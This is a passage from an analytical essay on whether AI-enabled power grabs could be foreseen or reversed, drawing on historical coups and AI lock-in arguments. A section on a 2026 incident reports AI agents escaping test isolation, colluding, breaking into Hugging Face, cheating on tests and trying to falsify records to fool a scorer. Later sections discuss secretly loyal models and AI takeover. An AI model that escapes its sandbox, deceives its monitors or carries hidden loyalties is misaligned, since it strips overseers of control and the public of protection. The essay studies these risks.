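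Coups also fail because plotters have to guess what soldiers will do, and they guess wrong about half the time. Someone who commands obedient machines would have less to guess about and could rehearse the operation in simulation. Coup attempts are already rare, with 491 in more than 12,000 country-years, which probably means that most would-be plotters wait for good odds. Better information would let them wait for better odds. But the first person to attempt a coup with such machines would be using complicated new equipment, which often fails, in conditions that no rehearsal fully reproduces. The historical failure rate does not show which effect is larger.

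The following cases are more useful for seeing why attempts fail. Each also allows a rough test of whether the attempt would have failed if the forces involved had been machines that obeyed orders.

### Spain's second warning

One of Spain's two warnings came in November 1978, when the authorities uncovered a plan by Antonio Tejero, a lieutenant colonel in the Civil Guard, to capture the prime minister and cabinet. Many officers dismissed it as café talk. A military court sentenced Tejero to seven months in prison, and he kept his rank.

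On the evening of 23 February 1981, Antonio Tejero led about 200 civil guards into the lower house of Spain's parliament, firing into the ceiling, while deputies were voting on a new prime minister. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets, and other commanders were supposed to follow. General José Juste, who commanded the armoured division near Madrid, had heard from fellow officers that King Juan Carlos approved and that General Alfonso Armada, one of the plotters, was with the king. Juste telephoned the palace, learned that Armada was neither there nor expected, and held his division back. The king telephoned the regional commanders, then appeared on television in uniform shortly after one in the morning to order the armed forces to defend the constitution. The deputies walked out around midday.

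This time Spain acted on the warning. Tejero, Milans and, eventually, Armada received 30-year sentences. In October 1982 the authorities arrested officers who were planning another coup for the eve of a general election, and a 1984 law strengthened the civilian government's control of the military. Nobody has launched a coup in Spain since.

If the tanks and guards had been machines that obeyed the king, who was commander-in-chief, the Spanish coup might have ended sooner, because Tejero would have had nobody to lead. If each machine had obeyed its local commander instead, Milans would have been harder to dislodge. Machines that obey the top of the chain of command protect a government against its generals, but not against the person at the top.

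### The Capitol and Brasília

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump broke into the US Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes that made Joe Biden the next president. Trump had pressed Vice President Mike Pence, who was presiding, to reject some of the votes or delay counting them. Pence refused, and Congress finished the count before dawn the next day.

The plan exploited an obscure 1887 statute that was unclear about what the vice president could do. The Electoral Count Reform Act, which Biden signed in December 2022, describes the role as purely ministerial. It also raises the number of members needed to object to a state's votes from one in each chamber to a fifth of each, and lets candidates challenge a state's certification in federal court on a fast schedule. Congress had four years between the two counts and took almost two of them to pass the law.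 The count in January 2025 went smoothly, but it hardly tested the law because the losing candidate, who presided, had already conceded.

Americans never agreed on what happened at the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The House impeached Trump, and 57 senators voted to convict him, ten short of the number required. The Cline Center published a separate statement on the attack and was still revising it in December 2022. After returning to office in January 2025, Trump pardoned about 1,500 people charged over the attack. The Electoral Count Reform Act passed despite the disagreement because it was narrow and members of both parties could support it without settling what had happened. The protection it offers is also narrow. In December 2020 someone had drafted a presidential order for the military to seize voting machines. Trump never issued it, and the new law does not address such orders.

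No soldiers took part in Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election, so the question of whether obedient machines would have changed the outcome applies mostly to officials. Georgia's secretary of state refused to "find" the votes Trump asked for, and senior Justice Department lawyers threatened to resign when he considered installing a compliant attorney general. AI could take over much of these officials' work. It could not easily have replaced Vice President Pence, whose office the Constitution creates. But the District of Columbia's National Guard answers to the president, and if it had consisted of machines loyal to Trump, Congress might have needed his permission to return to its chamber on the night of January 6.

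Brazil's attempt came two years later. On 8 January 2023, a week after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became president, thousands of supporters of his defeated predecessor, Jair Bolsonaro, ransacked Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Many of them called on the army to intervene, but it did not. Lula put the capital's police under federal control, and officers detained well over a thousand people.

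Investigators then found a more serious plan that predated the riot. In late 2022, while still president, Bolsonaro had talked to the heads of the armed forces about a decree to overturn the election. The army and air force commanders later testified that they had refused to support it. Prosecutors said the navy commander had offered his troops. In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted Bolsonaro of attempting a coup, among other crimes, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. The electoral court had already barred him from office until 2030 in a separate case.

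The judges could use an existing law. In 2021, sixteen months before the riot, Brazil had replaced a national security statute left over from its military dictatorship and made it a crime to try to depose the elected government by force. The offence has to cover attempts, since a successful plotter is unlikely to face trial. The law was anticipatory in relation to Bolsonaro's plot, although its drafters had Brazil's history of coups to react to. Its deterrent effect may not last as long as the sentence suggests, because Congress passed a bill in December 2025 to shorten the prison terms.

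If Brazil's armed forces had been machines that took orders directly from the commander-in-chief, the outcome would have depended on the date. In December 2022 that was Bolsonaro, and two commanders' refusal would have mattered little. By 8 January 2023 it was Lula, and they would have obeyed him instead.

### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's case is the least reassuring because the timing was so close. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. A military decree that took effect at 11 p.m. banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and placed the media under military control. By then police were blocking the Assembly's gates, and its speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed over a fence to get in.

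Officers who controlled the restricted airspace over Seoul held up clearance for the special forces' helicopters for about forty minutes because nobody gave them a satisfactory explanation of the flight's purpose. The first helicopters landed at around 11:50. At about 12:30 soldiers broke windows to get into the main building, where staff had piled furniture against the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers. The session opened at roughly 12:48, and at 1:01 the 190 members present voted to end martial law under Article 77(5) of the constitution. The soldiers began to leave soon afterwards. Yoon did not announce that he would comply until nearly 4:30.

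Soldiers were thus inside the building for half an hour before the vote. The delay over the flight clearance lasted longer than that.

Other people also slowed the operation. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to drag people out of the chamber. Kwak did not have his men do it. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel from the command that defends the capital, told units following him to wait on the far side of a bridge. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon, it credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

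Machines built to obey the president probably would not have held up the flight to check its purpose, waited at the bridge or stopped at the chamber door. The 190 members probably could not then have voted to lift martial law. Yoon would still have had to govern a country that did not want martial law, but he would have got past the constitutional clause that stopped him.

South Koreans recognized Yoon's attempt as a power grab almost at once because the whole country watched it. A Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for insurrection in February 2026. Reform was less successful. The Assembly amended the martial law statute in July 2025 to keep soldiers and police out of its grounds unless the speaker lets them in, but an effort to strengthen the constitution failed the following spring. The amended statute also relies on soldiers knowing the law and being willing to follow it.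 If a future president sends AI systems instead, the rule will protect the Assembly only if those systems have been built to follow it over the president's orders.

### Munich, and what plotters learn

Failed plotters who survive can study their mistakes. On the evening of 8 November 1923, Adolf Hitler and armed followers took over a meeting in a Munich beer hall and forced Bavaria's leaders at gunpoint to pledge support for a march on Berlin. The leaders withdrew the pledge once free. The next day, state police fired on Hitler's column in the city centre, and four officers and more than a dozen marchers died.

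Germany recognised the 1923 Beer Hall Putsch as an attempt to overthrow the state and tried Hitler for treason. The court gave him five years, the minimum, and he was released before the end of 1924. A 1922 law, passed after nationalists murdered the foreign minister, required judges to deport foreigners convicted of treason. Hitler was an Austrian citizen, but the judges declined to apply the law because they considered him German in his thinking and feeling. Bavaria lifted the ban on his party early in 1925.

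After his 1923 putsch failed, Hitler concluded that he could not defeat the army and police and would have to get control of them lawfully. His party contested elections for the rest of the decade, and in 1930 he testified in court that he would take power only by constitutional means. He became chancellor in January 1933. Two months later, with the Communist deputies arrested or in hiding and armed Nazis in the building, parliament gave his cabinet the power to make laws without it. The authorities had had plenty of time for reform in the nine years after the putsch, but they had prepared for another one.

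Hugo Chávez took a similar path in Venezuela. He led a failed military coup in 1992, left prison under a presidential amnesty two years later, and won the presidency in 1998. He then gradually removed checks on his office.

Incumbents also learn from failed power grabs and may use them to strengthen their own position, as Turkey's president did after the 2016 coup attempt. The danger with AI-enabled attempts is that after a clumsy plot, such as one that relies on drones openly loyal to the plotter, legislators would regulate drones while the next plotter learned to hide such loyalty.

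### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was an AI safety incident rather than a power grab, because no person had ordered the break-in and the agents were not trying to gain control of a government or put anyone in office. It is relevant because it is the most prominent recent event that people have called a warning shot, and because the response shows how fast American institutions can react to an unfamiliar danger from AI.

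The agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to work in isolation. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported testimony by Chris Painter, who heads METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 had communicated with each other and about 700 had taken part in the attack. They had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it.

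In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It promised better isolation, closer monitoring and stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's life, and said it would slow capability growth when necessary to keep safeguards ahead.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had overlooked or not acted on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. State attorneys general had made a similar point in a letter of 3 August. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a blog essay that cites the letter, calls the general surprise at the attack more surprising than the attack itself. As with Tejero's café talk, people had the information but did not treat it as a warning.

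After OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, outside institutions moved quickly. A coalition of states demanded more information from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation in August. In September, senators from both parties sent separate inquiries (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked 16 questions and said it was reckless of OpenAI to keep testing after it detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He chaired a hearing on 30 September, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend.

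Two lawsuits followed. On 29 September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. Bonta also says the attack was "entirely foreseeable", a claim the court will have to judge (Huo, 2026, *California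 sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

New law has been slower and mostly Californian. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom cited AI agents that had worked together to defeat companies' security protocols. He had just signed a law that sets up a system for certifying independent organisations to check AI models for safety risks, though that bill was presumably already before the legislature when the attack took place. His order told state agencies to draft safety rules, including a "kill switch". Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) noted that this revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024. Like Mansfield's committee, the idea predated the incident but gained support only because of it, though this took two years rather than Mansfield's twenty-three. Members of Congress had introduced bills, including one described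 in SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, but none had become law by early December.

This offers supporters of reactive adaptation some encouragement, because a new kind of failure led to an outside investigation, a Senate hearing and a state lawsuit within four months. But every institution involved was intact, the victim was a company with strong reason to complain, and OpenAI cooperated with the investigators. It is also unclear how much of the lesson applies to power grabs. Independent checks on models could help uncover a hidden loyalty, but a kill switch would not help if the person planning the seizure controlled it.

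At the hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told senators that these incidents "are our warning shots" and that the next might end worse. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, suspects in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra 2026) that the world may not get another warning as clear. On the second-to-last day of its work, her team discovered that the agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions to fool an automated scoring system. She argues that the agents could easily have been much harder to catch if they had focused on fooling human investigators, and that a company might choose to cover up a future incident. Her worry is about AI systems that take power for themselves, but an executive could use the same abilities to hide something.

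### What a warning would look like

Events other than an armed coup attempt could also warn of an AI-enabled power grab. An exercise might show that military drones carry out an unlawful order if it comes from the head of state. An engineer might report that an executive had asked for a model that favoured the executive's interests. Auditors might find that a ministry's AI system withholds information from one party's legislators. A leader in a small country might successfully use loyal AI to cancel an election, which would be a disaster for that country but would warn others of the danger.

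Openly loyal systems would give the most notice. Davidson told AXRP that if a president insisted on military AI that obeyed presidential orders, people would very likely object that this made a coup possible. Legislators would be warned before any attempt, but in his scenario they lose anyway, because the president has supporters, claims to be following the normal chain of command, and has already punished people who resisted. Davidson expects the president to show no more force than necessary. Drones would clear away one protest that human soldiers might have left alone, and then the government would start to ignore inconvenient rulings. Each step would look like a slightly worse version of ordinary politics, so people would recognize the power grab slowly, as they did in Venezuela.

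Failed attempts to plant secret loyalties in AI models might give no warning at all. A failed military assault on a parliament is visible to everyone, but if an executive tries to train a hidden loyalty into a model and the training doesn't work, the model behaves normally. Nobody outside learns of the attempt, and the executive can try again with the next model. A loyalty that is successfully trained in but never has occasion to affect the model's behavior would also go unnoticed. These failures would not appear in any count of coups, so legislators could see a long period of calm whether or not anyone was trying.

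Even if someone discovered a model's hidden loyalty, it could be hard to tell whether anyone had planted it. The company could call it a training error, and that might be true. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's proposals for investigating misbehaving agents include tracing the behaviour to particular training runs and establishing whether the agents deceived people or colluded. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. OpenAI's leaders had reason to want the cause of the Hugging Face incident found, but leaders who had planted a loyalty would control the training records and have strong reason to obstruct the search.

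A plotter would not need to compromise every system. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% could be enough. Inaction may therefore not be a safe default for military AI. Soldiers who held back in Seoul helped the Assembly because the president needed them to act, but when a loyal minority is already acting for the plotter, restraint by the rest helps the plotter.

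There are still reasons to expect some warning. Hidden loyalties are technically difficult to build, so early versions may fail in ways that people notice. The Hugging Face agents were capable and persistent, and people still caught them. An executive who wanted to plant a loyalty today would probably have to involve researchers, any of whom could refuse or go to a reporter, as Christopher Pyle did over the army's domestic spying. But that warning depends on companies continuing to use people for the work, and AI already does a growing share of it.

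## Whether an AI-enabled seizure could be undone

People who want safeguards in advance argue that if the first serious attempt came without useful warning and succeeded, reactive adaptation would be impossible because no institution with the power to change the rules would be left. Some add that the new rulers would stay in power for decades, or forever. These two claims often appear together but rest on different evidence, and the argument for advance safeguards needs only the first.

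### Sixteen years in Chile

After Chile's coup of September 1973, the armed forces closed Congress and banned political parties. The courts stayed open, but judges rejected nearly all of the thousands of petitions lawyers filed for people the security forces had detained. The regime killed more than 3,000 people. In October 1988 General Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum on whether he should rule for another eight years, and an elected president succeeded him in March 1990.

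Chile's 1973 coup disabled the institutions that could have corrected it, and the regime lasted sixteen and a half years. Chileans could change their laws after 1990, but they could not reverse the deaths of the 1970s.

With most dangers, societies accept that somebody will be hurt before the rules improve. Investigators study a plane crash, for example, and later planes are safer. Someone who thinks sixteen years of Pinochet is too much harm to accept for a lesson has reason enough to reject that approach for power grabs, even if every dictatorship eventually ends. The likely length of a dictatorship still affects how much a society should give up to prevent one, and a permanent regime would leave no later chance to apply the lesson.

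Even the loss of institutions can be partial. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress with the army's help in April 1992. Under foreign pressure he held elections for a new one, but his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, legislators and the owners of television channels, and filmed many of the payments. In September 2000 one of the tapes aired on a small cable channel that Montesinos had not bought. By the end of November Fujimori was in Japan and no longer president.

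One channel outside the government's control was enough to start its collapse. But Montesinos paid bribes because he depended on people who might otherwise have refused, and the payments left evidence on tape. If obedient AI systems had done those people's work, he would have had nobody to bribe, and the tapes would not have existed.

### What has ended dictatorships

Foreign armies ended some of the worst regimes. The Allies destroyed Hitler's regime twelve years after he took power, and Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979. Foreign countries can also undermine a regime by example. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. AI would remove these pressures only if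 it put one government far ahead of all the others. But foreign rescue was never much of a safeguard for the largest states, since nobody is likely to invade a country with nuclear weapons to restore its constitution.

Rulers also die, and their successors may want something else. Caplan considers such successions by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. In Spain, General Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his heir and had him swear loyalty to the regime's principles. Within three years of Franco's death in 1975, the new king had helped replace the dictatorship with a democracy, which he defended against Tejero's coup in 1981. A ruler who could leave the state to AI systems might avoid such a reversal, because, as 80,000 Hours points out, these systems could preserve a dead leader's values permanently. Better medicine might also keep the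 ruler alive. Most dictators lose power before old age kills them, though, and an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which Forethought cites, suggests that the average one would rule for only four more years if nobody aged.

Rulers often lose power because the people around them desert. In February 1986 the Philippine defence minister and a senior general turned against President Ferdinand Marcos. Crowds surrounded their camps to protect them, troops would not fire on the crowds, and Marcos left the country within four days. Pinochet's defeat in 1988 also depended on colleagues. On the night of the referendum, before the government had admitted defeat, the air force commander told reporters that the opposition had won. He then refused to grant Pinochet emergency powers. AI would probably weaken this check more than any other, because the loyalty to one leader that makes a seizure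 possible would also prevent desertion afterwards. Forethought distinguishes rebellions that a regime's essential supporters start or tolerate from those that succeed despite their steady opposition. Automating the supporters' work with reliably loyal systems would eliminate the first kind. The second kind could still succeed, but only if the regime were not much stronger than its population.

Strikes work when a ruler needs the strikers. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers cut off most of the Shah's revenue, and he left the country in January 1979. Rose Hadshar told Qureshi that labour is valuable to people partly because nobody can take it from them. A government that locks workers up still needs them to do the work. If AI could do all economically valuable work, people would have nothing to withhold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that a state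 funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less need to keep its citizens productive or content. Mass protest would also be less effective, because unarmed crowds usually win when soldiers change sides or stand aside, as they did in Manila, and seldom defeat an army that is willing to shoot.

Economic failure acts through the other causes by leaving soldiers unpaid, bringing people into the streets and making a country weaker than its rivals. A regime with a productive AI economy might avoid it altogether. A poor regime with machines that obey it might survive it, since machines with power and spare parts keep working when food prices rise. Even without AI, North Korea's government survived the loss of its Soviet patron and a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and it passed power from father to son twice.

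How long a dictatorship lasts depends partly on how many of these causes AI weakens. Suppose a dictatorship faces five independent dangers, each with a 2% chance of ending it in any year. The total risk is about 10% a year, so the regime lasts ten years on average. Removing one danger extends the average to only about twelve and a half years, which is why curing old age alone would do so little for dictators. Removing four extends it to fifty. The figures are invented, and real causes are not independent, but in general each removal adds more time than the one before. AI that replaced soldiers, officials and workers could remove several causes at once, making decades of rule plausible, but a regime would be permanent only if every cause were removed.

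### The argument that a regime could last indefinitely

The main claim of Forethought's lock-in paper is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper says little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution, and it allows that almost nobody might want one whose goals they could not later change.

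The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that AGI exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The second is that people can align it, meaning they can build systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given. The third is that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it.

Forethought thinks the alignment assumption could hold without a full solution to alignment. Aligning human-level systems would be enough. A dominant institution could ban competing systems, so it could use slow and expensive methods to check its own. The systems also wouldn't need exactly the right values. A ruler might prefer a machine that mostly shared the regime's goals to a long line of human heirs who each moved a little further from them.

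The first task would be to preserve the goals. Earlier rulers could leave behind only writings and successors, but an institution with AGI could store whole artificial minds and consult them about new situations. It could protect this data by keeping several copies. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about three times in 10,000, and a vote among five about once in 100,000. An earthquake can destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would store its copies in many parts of the world to keep the risks independent.

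Keeping the systems loyal is harder, because they have to learn about a changing world and what they learn might change their goals. For important decisions, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original system, or ask many copies with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority. It could also have copies with less exposure to new ideas supervise the others. Testing would help, but a disloyal system might misbehave only when it saw something its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The paper proposes supervising systems closely whenever something unprecedented appears and examining their internal computations. An institution that feared change enough could also forbid philosophy or halt technological progress. Forethought is less sure of this part of the argument than of the rest, since nobody can list every way an AI system's goals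 might drift.

The last task is defence. The institution could make as many loyal systems as it liked, so it could assign one to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight advanced AI chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, more than the average American produced. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. If that trend continued, the annual cost would fall to roughly $300 to $15,000 after ten years. The paper suggests that a dominant institution would probably not need to watch everyone so closely. It might only have to stop people from building powerful weapons, creating a rival institution or leaving for space.

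Someone who had just seized one country would not meet the assumption of dominance. The paper's example is an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up. However, the paper also describes how a regime could get there in stages, by first making itself secure for a few decades and using that time to learn how to last for centuries. The same methods could protect a democracy by making violent overthrow impossible while still letting people change the government by voting.

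In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar gives two reasons why the usual pressure from other countries might disappear. First, a single power might come to dominate the world, leaving no rival to invade it or show its people a better way to live. Second, even if several powers survived, AI might let them make agreements that nobody could break.

Dictators have found such agreements hard to keep. Hitler and Stalin divided eastern Europe in August 1939, and Hitler invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later. If both sides had handed their weapons to AI systems that each had inspected, and that would act against whichever side broke the agreement, neither could have gained by cheating. With such systems, several autocrats could divide the world permanently. Hadshar says it is not clear that this will be technically possible. Each side would have to be confident that the other had not secretly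 made the shared systems loyal to itself, and this would be harder if both sides were skilled at hiding such loyalties.

### An estimate from November 2026

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold would put the chance that they hold and such a small group ends up in control at about 12%.

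Most of the risk involves heads of government. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other, a democracy's leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total risk. nonplus rates these lower mainly because a company's own government can notice that it is growing too powerful and stop it. The large share of risk involving heads of government complicates proposals that rely mainly on governments for safeguards.

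nonplus warns that the ranges are wide. The estimates mix gut judgments with a simple model, and the model's inputs are themselves gut judgments. The division between routes may be more useful than the total, because it follows from an argument that readers can check.

The 23% is also not the chance of an AI-enabled power grab, because it includes cases where an autocrat who already rules a country overtakes the democracies without seizing anything at home. A president who used AI to take over one country and ruled it for thirty years would not count unless that led to control of humanity's future. The figure also doesn't give the chance that a successful seizure would be permanent. Estimating that would require knowing how many seizures fell short of world control and whether their victims reversed them.

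### Rivals, unreliable machines and bad decisions

The most obvious reason to doubt that a seizure would last is that other governments would still have their own armies and AI, and rival companies would still have their own AI. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other in the relevant capabilities. A plotter with the help of one company might therefore face opponents with nearly the same technology.

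A gap of a few months gives less protection when AI is improving quickly. In an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, the leader could get much further ahead in that time. Cotra thinks that countries which relied on AI for their defence would be in an extremely precarious position, particularly during such an explosion. Rival governments might also prefer to do business with the new ruler, as many did with Pinochet. The survival of rival governments makes permanent rule much less likely, but it does much less to bring back a closed legislature, and people in the captured country could wait a long time for outside pressure to work.

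The new ruler would also have to trust the AI systems. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that fear of misaligned AI could deter people from attempting a power grab, because the AI might turn on them. OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests in July 2026, which gave would-be plotters some reason for this fear. Cotra raises the worse possibility that, if the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals.

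The unreliability of AI could prevent a seizure by deterring plotters, but it offers little hope of reversing one. Forethought argues that if people fail to solve alignment and keep building more capable systems anyway, misaligned AI will probably end up in charge. The human ruler would lose power, but the courts and legislature would not get it back. Unreliable AI is therefore a good reason to doubt that one person could rule indefinitely, but it gives little reason to expect institutions to recover.

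Dictators also make terrible mistakes. In April 1982 Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands, expecting Britain not to fight for them. Britain did fight, and the Argentine garrison surrendered in June. The president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, lost office within days, and Argentina held free elections the following year. Dictators are prone to such errors because their subordinates are afraid to bring them bad news.

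AI might help with this problem, because an AI adviser with no career to protect could tell a ruler the truth. It might also make the problem worse, because a system trained to please the ruler could flatter more convincingly than any human courtier. The lock-in argument also assumes that the regime survives long enough to learn from its mistakes. That is reasonable for an institution with no rivals, but a ruler who controls one country among many might lose power after a single failed war, as Galtieri did.

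AI can help citizens as well as rulers. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds that AI gives authoritarian leaders greater scale, speed and efficiency, and has become a crucial tool of repression. It also finds that AI helps people organise, resist and hold governments to account, and that autocrats now have far more trouble hiding corruption. But activists today can use widely available models, and rulers still depend on human police and officials who may be ashamed or frightened when their conduct becomes public. A regime that had cut off the public's access to good AI and automated its police would have less to fear from exposure.

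### Losing power without a decisive moment

Another objection is that people could lose power so slowly that there is no single moment after which correction becomes impossible, as the case for acting first suggests there is. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, and it doesn't require anyone to plot to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. As AI becomes the more competitive choice for work, decisions, art and companionship, that need disappears, and people's loss of influence becomes effectively irreversible.

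Hadshar described to Qureshi how this might look in the United States. Elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates, increasingly using AI systems that favour the technology companies running them. Most people have no job and depend on the state, so the candidate who promises the best handouts wins. People are growing richer and go along with it. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what the public believes.

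Slow erosion can help reactive adaptation by giving people time to respond. Poland's Law and Justice party took office in 2015, brought the constitutional court and the public broadcaster under its influence, and changed how the country appointed judges. But it still had to hold elections, and it lost its majority in October 2023. The opposition had eight years to gather evidence and persuade voters. Repair has been slow because a president allied with the old government blocked changes to the courts, but the new majority could still attempt it through the legislature. AI could make such resistance easier. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines citizens using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise.

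Gradual change can also defeat reactive adaptation, because there may be no event to react to. In the 1970s, Congress acted on the evidence of opened letters, copied telegrams and a president's own recordings. A slow decline in how much voters matter produces no comparable evidence, and each step may be lawful and even popular. Even if people notice the decline, they might not be able to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues explain that if people try to use the state to protect their economic power, the companies that gain from replacing workers will use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. That influence brings them more wealth, so the next attempt at reform faces stronger opposition.

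A seizure of power can become slightly harder to reverse each year until nobody can reverse it, even if there is no identifiable last chance. Forethought makes a similar point about stability, which could increase over centuries without any sharp point at which a society's values became fixed. Reactive adaptation therefore depends on whether institutions learn faster than reversal becomes harder.

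AI could speed up the entrenchment of a power grab without speeding up efforts to reverse it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while human thought and institutional schedules stayed slow. It compares this to living through the last hundred years of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the usual pace, eighty years of technological progress would occur in the eight years that Polish voters took to change their government.

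## The Collingridge dilemma applied to political power

Ordinary technologies also become harder to reverse as time passes. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a society could control it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). This dilemma supports part of each side's case in the dispute over AI-enabled power grabs, because early rules are partly guesses and late rules are harder to impose.

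One of Collingridge's examples was the motor car. In May 1906 the British minister for local government told the House of Commons that local bodies kept complaining to him about the dust that cars raised on country roads (Hansard, 1906). He was passing the complaints to a Royal Commission. The commission proposed, among other measures, a speed limit of 5 miles per hour for some heavy lorries and a vehicle tax to pay for better roads (Cunnane, *Royal conclusions*). Its members could hardly have regulated smog, because nobody showed how exhaust fumes produce it until the 1950s, when millions of people already drove to work.

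### Entrenchment

A technology is entrenched when a society has arranged so much around it that changing course is slow and expensive. Entrenchment has at least four parts, and the car is an example of each.

Sunk cost is money that nobody can recover, such as the price of a motorway or an engine factory. Dependence means that other things stop working if the technology goes, as a suburb does without cars. Skills disappear too. Cities that scrapped their trams lost the people who knew how to run them. Organised interests are the companies, workers and users who will fight a change. According to a book review published by Resilience, American car companies promoted the idea of "jaywalking" and got cities to punish it, which moved responsibility for road safety from drivers to pedestrians. *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2019) summarises Collingridge's view that entrenchment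 also affects the debate, by giving the existing arrangement an unfair advantage over any alternative.

### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He expected people to make mistakes, so he wanted them to choose technologies that would let them survive those mistakes. A good decision has a low "control cost", his term for the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong. Its errors also show up quickly and make little difference to the final result. When nobody knows the control cost in advance, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs. Many small power stations are therefore safer than a few huge ones, even if each unit of electricity costs more.

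He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners forecast high growth in demand and build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers then use the extra supply, which seems to confirm the forecast, and the planners build again.

Genus and Stirling list the warning signs that Collingridge associated with inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Companies that build AI data centres face all four, but a ministry that rents AI agents faces almost none, since it can start with one office and cancel the contract if the agents perform badly. By Collingridge's engineering criteria, replacing officials with AI therefore looks like a flexible decision.

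The criteria do not cover who would make the correction. Lead in petrol harmed children, but governments kept the authority to ban it, and a regulator could still win a difficult fight with the industry. When a technology shifts political power, the party that has to make the correction may be the one that gained from the mistake. An incumbent whose orders now meet less resistance has little reason to restore that resistance. Other institutions may want a correction but no longer be able to make one, because the officials who once carried out their decisions are gone.

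Collingridge's remedy assumes that neither of these things has happened. He later wrote that learning by trial and error requires "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto", and a power grab removes those vetoes.

### Replacing officials in three stages

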